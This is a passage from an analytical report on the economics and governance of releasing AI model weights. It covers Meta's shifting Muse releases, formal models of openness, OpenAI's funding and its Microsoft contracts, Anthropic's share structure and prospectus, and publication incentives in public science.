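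By July Meta was competing on price for developers' business. Zuckerberg complained that other labs had "very high margins". DeepLearning.AI, an education company, pointed out in *Meta Sparks A Price War* that Meta can afford to charge less because advertising can pay for its models.

Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 on 5 August, again without releasing the weights. DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* lists two sets of prices. Customers paid $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, or 10 and 20 cents if they let Meta train future models on their prompts and the answers. Meta was giving up more than nine tenths of the price in return for this data, which it would not get from a customer running a downloaded copy.

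Five days later the company changed course again, releasing Muse Glimmer, a model small enough for a laptop, under the Apache 2.0 licence and promising to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay in favour of American open models alongside the release. The analyst Nick Patience focused more on the business reasons. He read the release as a way for Meta to reach people on devices it does not control (*Meta Reopens Its Models*, Patience, 2026).

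On 2 September Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would open the model. On 12 October it launched its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and kept both closed. It sells Wonder through its API but offers Wonder Full only to subscribers of its coding product, according to *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models* (Kanchwala, 2026). Three days later Meta kept its August promise by releasing Muse Spark Open, which it announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026). The model has 816 billion weights, and Meta gave it extra safety training first.

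In 2024 Meta gave away its best model. By October 2026 it was still giving a model away, but a weaker one than those it sold. The timing fits the explanation that Meta closed its models once it had something to sell, since Zuckerberg's main argument from 2024 no longer applied, but it doesn't prove that this was the reason. Meta had also changed the people in charge, spent billions of dollars on catching up and raised concerns about safety, and it closed Muse Spark before it could have earned much from selling access.

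### Do companies close what they can sell?

OpenAI fits the pattern better than Meta does. It stopped publishing the weights of its main models with GPT-3 in 2020, the year it began selling access to its models.

Alibaba is a less clear case. In November 2026 it launched Qwen4-Max, which it said rivalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba did not release the weights. But it had already kept earlier Max models closed, including Qwen2.5-Max in January 2025. Alibaba has long given away most of its models and charged for the best ones, so keeping Qwen4-Max closed was hardly a change of policy.

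| Company | Main products | Models it gives away | Its strongest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | Nemotron | Open-weight |
| IBM | Software and consulting | Granite | Open-weight |
| Alibaba | Online retail and cloud computing | Most Qwen models | Closed |
| Meta | Advertising, and now model access | Muse Glimmer, Muse Spark Open | Closed |
| OpenAI | Subscriptions and model access | gpt-oss | Closed |
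| Moonshot (China) | Subscriptions and model access | Kimi | Open-weight |

Moonshot and DeepSeek sell access to their models but also publish the weights of their best ones. Mistral closed its flagship in February 2024, when it began selling it, but released Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0 in December 2025. All three companies are behind the American leaders and may need users more than they need a high price. Companies that sell their models seem to keep them closed mainly when customers would pay a premium for that particular model.

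### Formal models of the choice

Economists have built mathematical models of this decision. In one by Xu and colleagues, a developer sets a fee and a degree of openness for its AI model. A customer, such as a firm that makes a coding assistant, adapts that model to its product. Later a rival offers a cheap model of its own, and the customer chooses again which model to use.

Openness affects that second choice in two ways. It makes the first model easier to adapt, so the customer uses it more and learns how to get good results from it. But the customer can also reuse the published tools and information with the rival's model. Let η be the degree of openness, α the amount of use before the rival arrives, and k the strength of learning, meaning how much each unit of use lowers the later cost of adapting the same developer's model. If both developers then charge the same low fee, the customer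 stays with the first one when

k × α ≥ η

Xu and colleagues call the effect of use a data flywheel. In their model, the knowledge builds up at the customer's firm and the developer does not train on anyone's data. The developer can charge either a high fee or a low one. With one set of values from the paper, where 1.5 is full openness, its most profitable choices are as follows:

| Strength of learning (k) | Openness (η) | Fee | Does the customer stay? |
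|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.50 | 2.5 | No |
| 0.20 | 0.33 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 0.25 | 1.29 | 0.5 | Yes |

When learning is weak, the developer expects to lose the customer, so it opens everything and charges as much as it can until then. When learning is somewhat stronger, it can keep the customer, but only by withholding most of what the rival could use. When learning is stronger still, the developer cuts its fee to encourage use, and the experience the customer gains keeps it loyal even though the developer discloses a lot.

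In the last case, a law that requires full openness can leave people worse off overall. The developer can no longer keep the customer, so it has no reason to charge a low fee and raises it from 0.5 to 2.5. The customer then puts about 40 per cent less effort into adapting the model before the rival arrives. Adapting the rival's model afterwards is easier, but the law does net harm if the early loss is larger than this later gain.

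A subsidy for using AI can fail for a similar reason. It increases use even at the high fee, which makes charging that fee more attractive to the developer. Under some conditions, the developer discloses less and raises its fee by more than the subsidy, so the customer pays more than before. Under other conditions, a small subsidy benefits everyone.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Xu and colleagues hold the quality of the models fixed, although frontier labs compete mostly on quality, and they assume that a customer's experience with one model is worthless with a rival's. When they let the customer carry some of that experience over, the harm from an openness law can disappear. Developers' quick move from Llama to Qwen suggests that quite a lot of it carries over in practice.

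*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer et al., 2025) studies a regulator that sets a minimum degree of openness and a fixed penalty for falling short. The developer chooses how open to make its model, and a second firm adapts the model and shares the revenue with the developer. If the penalty is smaller than the revenue the developer would lose by being open, the developer closes the model completely and pays the penalty. When the second firm adds little to the model, preventing this takes a penalty about five times as large for a model that performs five times as well. A fine that would make a developer with a weak model comply may therefore be a minor expense for a frontier lab. This result assumes that a company's only direct reward from openness is reputation, an assumption that fits Nvidia poorly.

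The European Union's AI Act also rewards openness by exempting open-source models from some documentation duties. But the exemption ends roughly where frontier models begin, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. It therefore gives Meta little reason to release its best model openly.

Jamison and Yu studied 95 open-weight models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025. They estimated that the immediate gains from openness were worth less than half of what it cost the owners, and only Alibaba showed a clear short-term return. They explain the shortfall by the long-term value of having many developers build on a model. They did not observe this value. They assumed that companies choose the most profitable degree of openness, then calculated how large the future gains would have to be to justify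 that choice. If Meta gave away too much in 2024, their estimate of its future gains would be too high.

Jamison and Yu also estimate that greater openness went with more adoption for most models in their sample, but that the effect shrank as quality rose and became negative for the best ones. They suggest this is because few developers have the hardware to run a very large model, so developers gain less from having the weights.

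### A third of the work and 4 per cent of the revenue

In July 2026 Mozilla estimated that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but earn only 4 per cent of the revenue. If both figures are right, closed models earn about 12 times as much for the same amount of work.

The first figure is uncertain because it comes from text processed on OpenRouter, whose customers are mostly developers who like to compare models. They are not typical of ChatGPT users or of companies that buy directly from Anthropic. OpenRouter's data also leave out models that firms run on their own machines, and counting those would raise the open share. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites the same Mozilla report but puts the share at 20 per cent, which would make the difference in earnings sixfold. Under either figure, open models bring in far less revenue relative to their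 use.

Much of the gap comes from prices. Björkegren cites two studies that found open models to be 70 to 90 per cent cheaper than closed models of equal ability. Anyone with enough chips can offer a downloaded model to customers, so competition pushes the price down towards the cost of running it. The developer that paid for the training may receive nothing. Krikorian adds that closed companies profit from making their products expensive to leave, which is harder with an open model.

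Sales of open models therefore cannot pay for frontier research at present. If one open developer matched Anthropic's spending of nearly $10 billion a quarter and received all the revenue that goes to open models, it would break even only if the whole market were worth about $250 billion a quarter. A company that follows the leaders can spend much less, so sales might support a good open model some months behind them. The developer of an open frontier model needs money from elsewhere, such as advertising, chips, cloud computing, a government or patient investors. Mozilla's figure does not capture all of these gains. For example, if a free model leads someone to buy an Nvidia chip, Nvidia profits but the model earns no revenue.

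### Who benefits from corporate openness

Companies that give away models for commercial reasons may strengthen their own position. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made this criticism in *Nature* in 2024, arguing that even a very open model leaves control of chips, data and the main development tools with a few large firms. Outsiders improve the model without pay, and the company that released it can use their work. The company can also use the word "open" to argue against regulation.

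Events in 2026 give the criticism some support. Nvidia and Microsoft would both gain from the policy in the letter they signed in July. Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open on Hugging Face and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Chen, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*). A customer without a large computer of its own may well pay one of those three companies to run the model.

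Supporters of open models reply that customers are still better off than they would be with closed ones. The July letter argued that open weights let customers avoid depending on a single supplier and keep control of what they build. Customers did gain on price, because Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's models brought prices down sharply in 2024 and other developers had to respond. DeepSeek was also a small company by industry standards at the time, so openness had not kept newcomers out.

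Open weights seem to increase competition between models, but they do much less to reduce the concentration of computing power. They may not prevent dependence on one supplier either. Krikorian, who supports open models, thinks power is moving to the software around them, which determines what an AI agent remembers and which accounts and files it can reach. He compares users of this software to farmers who own their tractors while the manufacturer controls the tractors' software. A firm could change its model in an afternoon and still be unable to transfer its agent's memory.

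## How investors, contracts and charters shape release decisions

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory funded by donations. It said it wanted to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and would encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code. In 2025 it took in more than $20 billion and kept the weights and methods of its main models secret. OpenAI is the best single case for studying how funding affects release, because its source of money changed while some of its leaders stayed the same.

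### How OpenAI came to need investors

OpenAI's first backers pledged $1 billion (Murray and Andhov, 2026, *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*) but gave much less. OpenAI later said the nonprofit had received less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. By 2017 its leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year, mainly for computing power, and no donor was offering that much.

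Law professors Murray and Andhov describe open development as one of OpenAI's two founding principles. In its certificate of incorporation, however, OpenAI made only a looser legal commitment to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable".

In private, the founders already expected to share less. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the public announcement, Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and the others that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He explained that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in 2024, after Musk sued it.

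In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary controlled by its nonprofit. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and any further profit would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", but such a high cap still gave them plenty of reason to want sales.

In July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI said at the time that the obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, but that this would change its focus. It planned to license some of its technology instead, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. A company will pay for a licence only if its competitors cannot get the same technology for free, so from then on OpenAI's need for money gave it a reason to withhold models.

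Less than a year later, in June 2020, OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 through its own servers, and in September Microsoft announced an exclusive licence to the model itself. OpenAI said it was selling access instead of publishing the weights because sales would help pay for research, few outsiders could afford to run such a large model, and the company could cut off anyone who misused it.

### Did OpenAI's leaders come to see more danger?

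The third of those reasons suggests a different explanation, that OpenAI closed its models because its leaders thought they were dangerous. There is good evidence that they worried about this before they had anything to sell. In his 2016 email, Sutskever was responding to an essay about the risks of open AI research, and he took seriously the possibility that someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware could use published work to build an unsafe system. In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. It withheld the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019, a month before it announced the for-profit subsidiary.

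Sutskever still held this view in 2023, when he told *The Verge* that OpenAI had been "flat out" wrong to share its research so openly, given how powerful he expected AI to become.

But concern about danger explains only part of the pattern. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 after nine months, having found no strong evidence of misuse, but it never did the same for GPT-3. From July 2022, anyone could download BLOOM, a model of about the same size. BLOOM was weaker in many uses, but once it was available, keeping GPT-3 closed could have done little to protect the public, though it still protected OpenAI's sales and Microsoft's licence.

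The order of events doesn't show whether fear of misuse or the need for revenue led OpenAI to withhold models either, because its leaders had recognised their need for billions of dollars before they wrote the charter. The two motives probably worked together. Fear of misuse can explain why OpenAI first held a model back, but the need for revenue better explains why it kept doing so after that danger had passed.

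### What Microsoft's contracts allowed

Microsoft went on to invest more than $13 billion in OpenAI, and its licence let it put OpenAI's models into its own products. In late 2022 it tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the two companies' joint safety board had reviewed the tests. *The New York Times* reported this in 2024, and Microsoft confirmed it after first denying it.

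The nonprofit's board formally controlled OpenAI, but it did not control every release. Helen Toner, a director at the time, has said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being candid with it. He returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. Nearly all the staff had threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and many of them were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The directors could legally remove Altman, but they could not run the laboratory without its staff and Microsoft's computers.

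Neither company has published the full contract between them. In October 2025, though, OpenAI (2025) released a joint summary of a new agreement, which divides Microsoft's rights into two groups:

| What Microsoft may use | Until when |
|---|---|
| Models and products | 2032 |
| Research, defined as the "confidential methods" used to develop models and systems | 2030, or earlier if an expert panel verifies that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence (AGI) |

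The research group includes models that OpenAI builds only for internal use. It excludes model architecture, weights, and the code for running and fine-tuning models, and Microsoft keeps its rights to these. So Microsoft loses access to OpenAI's methods at least two years before it loses access to the finished models. OpenAI may have pushed for the earlier cutoff because its methods are more valuable secrets than its finished models, though the summary gives no reason.

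Nothing in the summary forbids OpenAI from publishing its methods. But a published method is no longer confidential, and Google can use it as freely as Microsoft can. An investor that has paid for access to secrets has an interest in keeping them secret, whether or not its contract requires OpenAI to ask permission before publishing.

The summary also states that OpenAI is "now able to release open weight models that meet requisite capability criteria". The word "now" suggests that an earlier agreement restricted such releases. The restriction was not necessarily a ban, since OpenAI had published the weights of gpt-oss less than three months before and those of Whisper, a speech recognition model, in 2022. Microsoft may have had to approve each release, or the restriction may have covered only some kinds of model. The criteria are also secret. Presumably they set an upper limit, so that OpenAI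 cannot give away a model as good as the ones Microsoft sells, but the same words could describe a minimum standard.

OpenAI (2026) announced further changes to its terms with Microsoft on 27 April 2026. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share until 2030 at the same percentage, but with a limit on the total.

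These changes weaken Microsoft's reasons for opposing an open release. With an exclusive licence, Microsoft would have lost something it had paid for if OpenAI gave the same model to everyone. Microsoft's share of revenue, which press reports have put at 20 per cent, still matters, but less than it did. If an open release cost OpenAI $1 billion in sales, Microsoft would at first receive $200 million less. But if OpenAI was going to reach the limit before 2030 anyway, Microsoft would receive the same total, only later. OpenAI did not mention open-weight models in the April announcement, so the October criteria may well still apply.

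### The 2025 restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

OpenAI completed a reorganisation on the day it published the October agreement. Its for-profit business became a public benefit corporation, and its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to Murray and Andhov, the Foundation owns 26 per cent of the corporation, Microsoft 27 per cent, and employees and other investors 47 per cent. The Foundation also has special rights to choose the corporation's directors.

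OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its restructuring plan, and they obtained conditions that bear directly on release. On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety committee can also halt the release of a model. Ordinary public benefit corporations have neither rule. There is no well-known case of the committee stopping a release, so it is hard to say how much this power matters in practice.

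Musk had sued in 2024 to undo the change. He argued that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had broken a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit into a business, and he accused Microsoft of helping them. He asked for $150 billion to go back to the charity. After a three-week trial, the jury took about two hours on 18 May 2026 to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The verdict was advisory, but the judge agreed with it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Musk said he would appeal.

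So no court has decided whether OpenAI's founding promises bound it or whether it broke them. Murray and Andhov think the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to keep a nonprofit to its purpose. In the United States, that job belongs mainly to state attorneys general, who had already settled for the 2025 conditions.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic had a commercial structure from the start, and its founders tried to build safeguards into it. On 26 October 2026 it filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public. Its public purpose, as stated on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The company must take into account that purpose, its stockholders' returns and the interests of people its conduct affects.

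Anthropic needs far more money than OpenAI did in 2019. In an amended filing, it reported about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue, although they are spread over about two decades and revenue has been growing fast.

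Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also its investors and lenders. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reviews the contracts filed with the company's prospectus. The chip maker Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, in place of rent for its chips. The notes normally carry 9 per cent interest, or almost $3.8 billion a year on the full amount. Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on whether Anthropic reaches certain revenue targets.

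These terms don't mention open weights, but they make releasing them financially risky. If Anthropic gave Claude away and its sales fell, it could miss the targets and lose funding as well as revenue. Its duty to balance interests would not help much, because Anthropic would still owe Broadcom the full amount even if the directors asked shareholders to accept lower profits.

Most of the investors have little say in how Anthropic is run. The company has five classes of common stock:

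| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but at most 49.9 per cent of the general vote together | Yes |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1 per cent of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the directors | No |
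| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that when most of the founders cannot agree, their share is voted in the same proportions as the Class A shares. The founders' share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders at the company. An employee who leaves for a competitor loses any Class E stock.

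The trust exists so that trustees with no financial stake in the company can hold it to its purpose. They have included Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, since June 2026. But the trust has less control over the board than "elects a majority" implies. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), an Associated Press report, counts seven seats. The trust fills three directly, and the other shareholders, in practice the founders, fill three more. The trust nominates the seventh director but needs the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control.

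The trust does not decide which models Anthropic releases. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter article, notes that the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the company and replace directors whose decisions they dislike. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders will largely run the company as long as they stay, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. He considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

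### What Anthropic tells investors about safety and profit

Anthropic devotes about 94 pages of its prospectus to risks. It warns investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In the amended version, Anthropic added that it may soon meet its safety framework's definition of AI-accelerated progress, which would trigger extra safety rules.

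Anthropic's prospectus gives investors no amount or formula for how much profit the company would give up for safety. Mowshowitz, who read it closely, inferred that Anthropic does not try to maximise profit completely, but he thought the prospectus played down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices to reduce that danger. He also noted that Anthropic supports slowing the development of frontier models only if the rest of the industry does the same.

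Anthropic had reasons to write it that way, since it wanted to sell shares and the news site Axios had suggested in June, in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), that the company's public benefit status might lead some investors to value it less. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share, and the Associated Press reported that the shares sold for $83. Demand evidently outweighed any discount for the charter, perhaps because buyers did not expect the charter to cost them much.

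### What a listed company has to reveal

American securities law forced Anthropic to publish things it had kept private for years, most clearly the terms of the trust. Early in October, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous explanation on the forum LessWrong, noted that the trust agreement was not public. On 22 October, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, still described the trust as opaque. Anthropic filed the agreement as an exhibit four days later.

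A company that sells shares to the public must disclose its finances, main business risks, major lawsuits, governance and important contracts. Once listed, it must also report its results every quarter. Outsiders learned from Anthropic's filings that more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, and about 250 of them at least $10 million.

In US securities law, information is "material" if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A company has to disclose material information only when a rule requires it or when leaving it out would make one of the company's other statements misleading. The US Supreme Court confirmed in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that silence alone does not violate the main rule against securities fraud. No rule requires an AI developer to disclose its weights, architecture, training recipe or data.

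Companies can also black out parts of the contracts they file. Item 601(b)(10)(iv) of Regulation S-K, the rulebook for these disclosures, allows this for details that are not material and that the company treats as private. Rijo found that Anthropic had used this rule to hide chip prices and the revenue targets in Google's contract. Investors therefore know that Google can withhold money if sales are too low, but they do not know the threshold.

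Listing on a stock exchange could make an AI company reveal more about its security after a theft. If Anthropic were listed and someone stole Claude's weights, the company would have four business days after judging the breach material to report its nature and likely effects. It could leave out technical details if disclosing them would hamper its response, and the US attorney general could allow a delay for national security reasons.

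Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the pressure on listed companies to be transparent could prove as powerful as Anthropic's other safeguards, because investors will ask a lot of questions and the company will want their trust. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, is less satisfied, because a prospectus is meant to warn investors about losing money and offers little to everyone else. He would like AI companies to publish a second prospectus about risks to the public. Listing can also discourage openness, since shareholders may sue over a statement that turns out to be misleading, which gives executives a reason to say less about unreleased models.

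### Who can enforce a public benefit charter

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation owe their duties to the company and its stockholders, but they have wide freedom to decide how to serve them. They could hold back a dangerous model on the ground that a disaster would ruin the business, and a court would be unlikely to second-guess them.

Directors have less freedom when the company is for sale. Gadinis gives the example of Twitter's directors in 2022, who would have found it hard to refuse Musk's very high offer even if they had thought he was the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other interests against the price. A public benefit charter therefore changes directors' legal duties most in a takeover, and much less in a choice between publishing a model's weights and selling access to it.

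The people a public benefit corporation is meant to benefit cannot enforce its directors' duty to balance their interests against those of stockholders. Under Delaware law, directors owe them no duty merely because they have an interest in the company's purpose. Only stockholders can sue over a failure to balance, and they must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At $83 a share, the $2 million threshold would be about 24,000 Anthropic shares. A rich critic could buy that many, but most stockholders who meet the threshold would probably prefer higher profits. The court would also defer to directors who had informed themselves and had no personal interest in the decision.

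Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its legal form, the public benefit corporation, permits directors to balance public interests against profit but does not make them accountable to anyone outside the company. It created the trust to address this lack of accountability.

Stockholders also have power over the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023) describes its original terms, under which the company and groups of large, long-standing stockholders could enforce the trust agreement, and a supermajority of stockholders could amend it without the trustees' consent. The three lawyers, two of whom worked for the firm that helped draft the trust, call this a failsafe against the trustees. It protects investors from trustees who go too far, but it also means the trust is weakest when most of the other owners oppose it.

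It is also hard to tell when a company has broken such a promise. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that people in Silicon Valley may sincerely believe that whatever they do is good for humanity, but may not know how to measure it. Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to report on its progress to stockholders at least every two years, but normally lets it choose its own standards. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) is organised around five goals the company chose itself, such as solving the technical problems of AI safety and sharing AI's benefits with everyone, and ends with comments from the trust.

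None of Anthropic's five goals is to publish its models or methods. A company with goals like these could argue, perhaps correctly, that responsible development requires secrecy, so even a charter that worked perfectly would not necessarily make a developer more open.

### Has a charter ever cost a company money?

Kreps thinks the real test will come when serving the public becomes costly. Anthropic has already made some expensive choices, though the largest does not concern release. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), it promised 5 per cent of its shares to a fund for charitable and other public purposes. Lichtenberg puts this at 846.8 million shares, which would be worth about $70 billion at $83 each. Anthropic owns the fund and can decide how to use it.

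In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude after Anthropic refused to let the military use it for every lawful purpose, ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic's Pentagon contract had been worth up to $200 million, little more than a day's revenue by that autumn. Losing other customers was a bigger risk, and the company warned investors that some might delay or cancel purchases because of the dispute.

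Anthropic accepted that risk for a principle, but the principle concerned how one customer could use a model already on sale. Managers who had held these views for years made the decision, and no public evidence suggests that the trust ordered it or that the charter required it.

Anthropic's decision to refuse Chinese customers is closer to a decision about release. In September 2025 it stopped serving mostly Chinese-owned companies, wherever they are based. An executive told the *Financial Times* that this would cost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic cited national security, but the rule also made it harder for Chinese competitors to learn from Claude, so an ordinary company might have done the same for commercial reasons.

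Anthropic had trained a first version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but did not release it, partly because it feared starting a race to build more powerful systems, as *Time* reported in 2024. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and had about 100 million users within two months. Claude did not go on general sale until 2023. By waiting, Anthropic may have lost the chance to lead the consumer market, though nobody can calculate the loss.

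Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation in 2022, though it had not yet set up the trust. Its founders had left OpenAI partly over safety and controlled the new company, so they could probably have held Claude back under an ordinary charter too. The charter would have mattered more if investors had tried and failed to force a release, but there is no sign that any did.

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical newsletter article, reports that the company removed this commitment on 24 February 2026, the same month it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The timing does not prove that investors asked for the change, and Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would achieve little if its competitors continued. But the trust and the public benefit charter were both in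 place by then, and neither prevented the change.

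## Why publicly funded science rewards publication

Universities judge researchers mainly by what they have published, because a hiring committee can hardly assess work that outside experts have not seen. A company, by contrast, can pay a researcher well for work that nobody outside it ever reads. The same person may therefore have good reason to publish a training method while working at a university but keep it secret while working at a company.

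### Credit for being first

In *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957), the sociologist Robert Merton described how scientists give up control of a discovery when they publish it, and in return other scientists recognise them as the first to make it. That recognition leads to jobs, grants and prizes. Someone who publishes the same discovery a month later gets much less.

A scientist can claim to be first without disclosing the discovery. In 1610 Galileo sent other astronomers a scrambled string of letters recording what he had seen around Saturn, so that he could later prove he had seen it first. A company that announces a record score but not the method behind it does much the same. Scientific journals ended the practice among scientists by giving credit only for results that others can read.

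In *Toward a new economics of science*, the economists Dasgupta and David (1994) explained why this arrangement suits whoever pays for research. A funder cannot easily tell how hard or how well a scientist is working, but it can see who published a result first. It gains little from a second discovery of the same thing, so it loses little by rewarding only the first. Scientists therefore hurry to publish. As Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) put it, the rule of priority "provides an incentive scheme for disclosure". David argues in *The Economic Logic of "Open Science"* that publication also improves knowledge, because other researchers can quickly discard unreliable findings and combine the sound ones with what they already know.

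Rewarding only the first scientist to publish a discovery makes research a risky way to earn a living, and universities reduce the risk by also paying a salary for teaching. The system also gives scientists a reason to say nothing until their paper is ready, and to withhold data that might yield another one. Instead of relying on credit alone, the leaders of the Human Genome Project required laboratories to release DNA sequences within 24 hours.

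Many scientists value publication enough to give up pay for it. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern compared the job offers each biologist had received and found that employers who let them publish tended to offer lower salaries. The leading AI companies can outbid universities by far more than the differences Stern measured, so the wish to publish may not keep many researchers in public jobs.

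### Why a public funder counts spillovers as gains

Richard Nelson explained in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) why governments have to pay for much of basic research. A firm will spend on research only up to the value it expects to capture. The benefits of basic research often appear years later in another industry, so firms do less of it than would be good for society. Benefits that go to people who did not pay for the research are called spillovers.

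Nelson's argument also implies that keeping a finding secret after someone has paid for it wastes part of its value, because reusing it costs almost nothing.

A company gains from secrecy when the profit it protects exceeds everything the company would get by disclosing. If publication saves a competitor a year of work, the company counts that as a loss, but a public funder that cares about everyone's benefit counts it as a gain. Let S be the value of spillovers, C the credit that the institution and its researchers earn, M the expected harm from misuse, and N any cost to national security. With little or no sales profit to protect, the public institution should release when

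S + C > M + N

Suppose a university has trained a model that 200 outside teams would adapt, each saving $250,000. Releasing it would also add a one-in-a-thousand chance of misuse that does $10 billion of damage. The table compares the university's decision with a company's, where the company owns an identical model and expects to lose $20 million in sales by giving it away.

| Invented figures, in millions of dollars | University | Company |
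|---|---|---|
| Savings for outside teams (S) | +50 | Not counted |
| Credit, goodwill and easier recruitment (C) | +5 | +5 |
| Expected harm from misuse (M) | −10 | −10 |
| Security cost (N) | 0 | 0 |
| Lost sales | 0 | −20 |
| Net value of release | +45 | −25 |

The university should release the model, but the company should not. The company would lose $15 million by releasing it, even if it ignored misuse.

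The university should keep the model to itself if the chance of that $10 billion disaster rises above 0.55 per cent, because the expected harm would then exceed the $55 million of benefits. The decision also depends on whose benefits count. A national government answers to its own taxpayers and might ignore foreigners. If nine tenths of the teams were abroad, it would then count only $5 million of savings, and release would just break even unless most of the possible harm also fell abroad.

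The researchers who usually decide whether to release a result receive credit for it but none of its benefit to society, so the priority system works for the public only as long as credit and benefit rise together. They roughly do for a new training method, since the more people use it, the more they cite it. The link is weaker for a model that thousands of small firms use without ever writing a paper.

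### Conditions on grants and computing time

Funders also require researchers to share their work, rather than relying only on the credit that publishing brings. Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research programme, has a budget of about €95 billion for 2021 to 2027. Under its standard grant agreement, recipients "must ensure open access to peer-reviewed scientific publications relating to their results". They must also share their research data under the principle "as open as possible as closed as necessary".

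The exceptions for data are broad. Recipients may withhold data if sharing it would harm their legitimate interests, including commercial ones, or the EU's competitive interests, though they must justify this in their data management plan. The agreement does not generally require recipients to publish a model's weights. A university could therefore publish a paper about a language model, keep the weights private and still meet the terms of its grant.

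Free computing time can also depend on publishing. The US Department of Energy runs some of the world's largest supercomputers, including the one at Argonne National Laboratory. Its Office of Science charges no fees for non-proprietary work "if the user intends to publish the research results in the open literature". A company that wants to keep its results private has to pay the full cost of its computer time.

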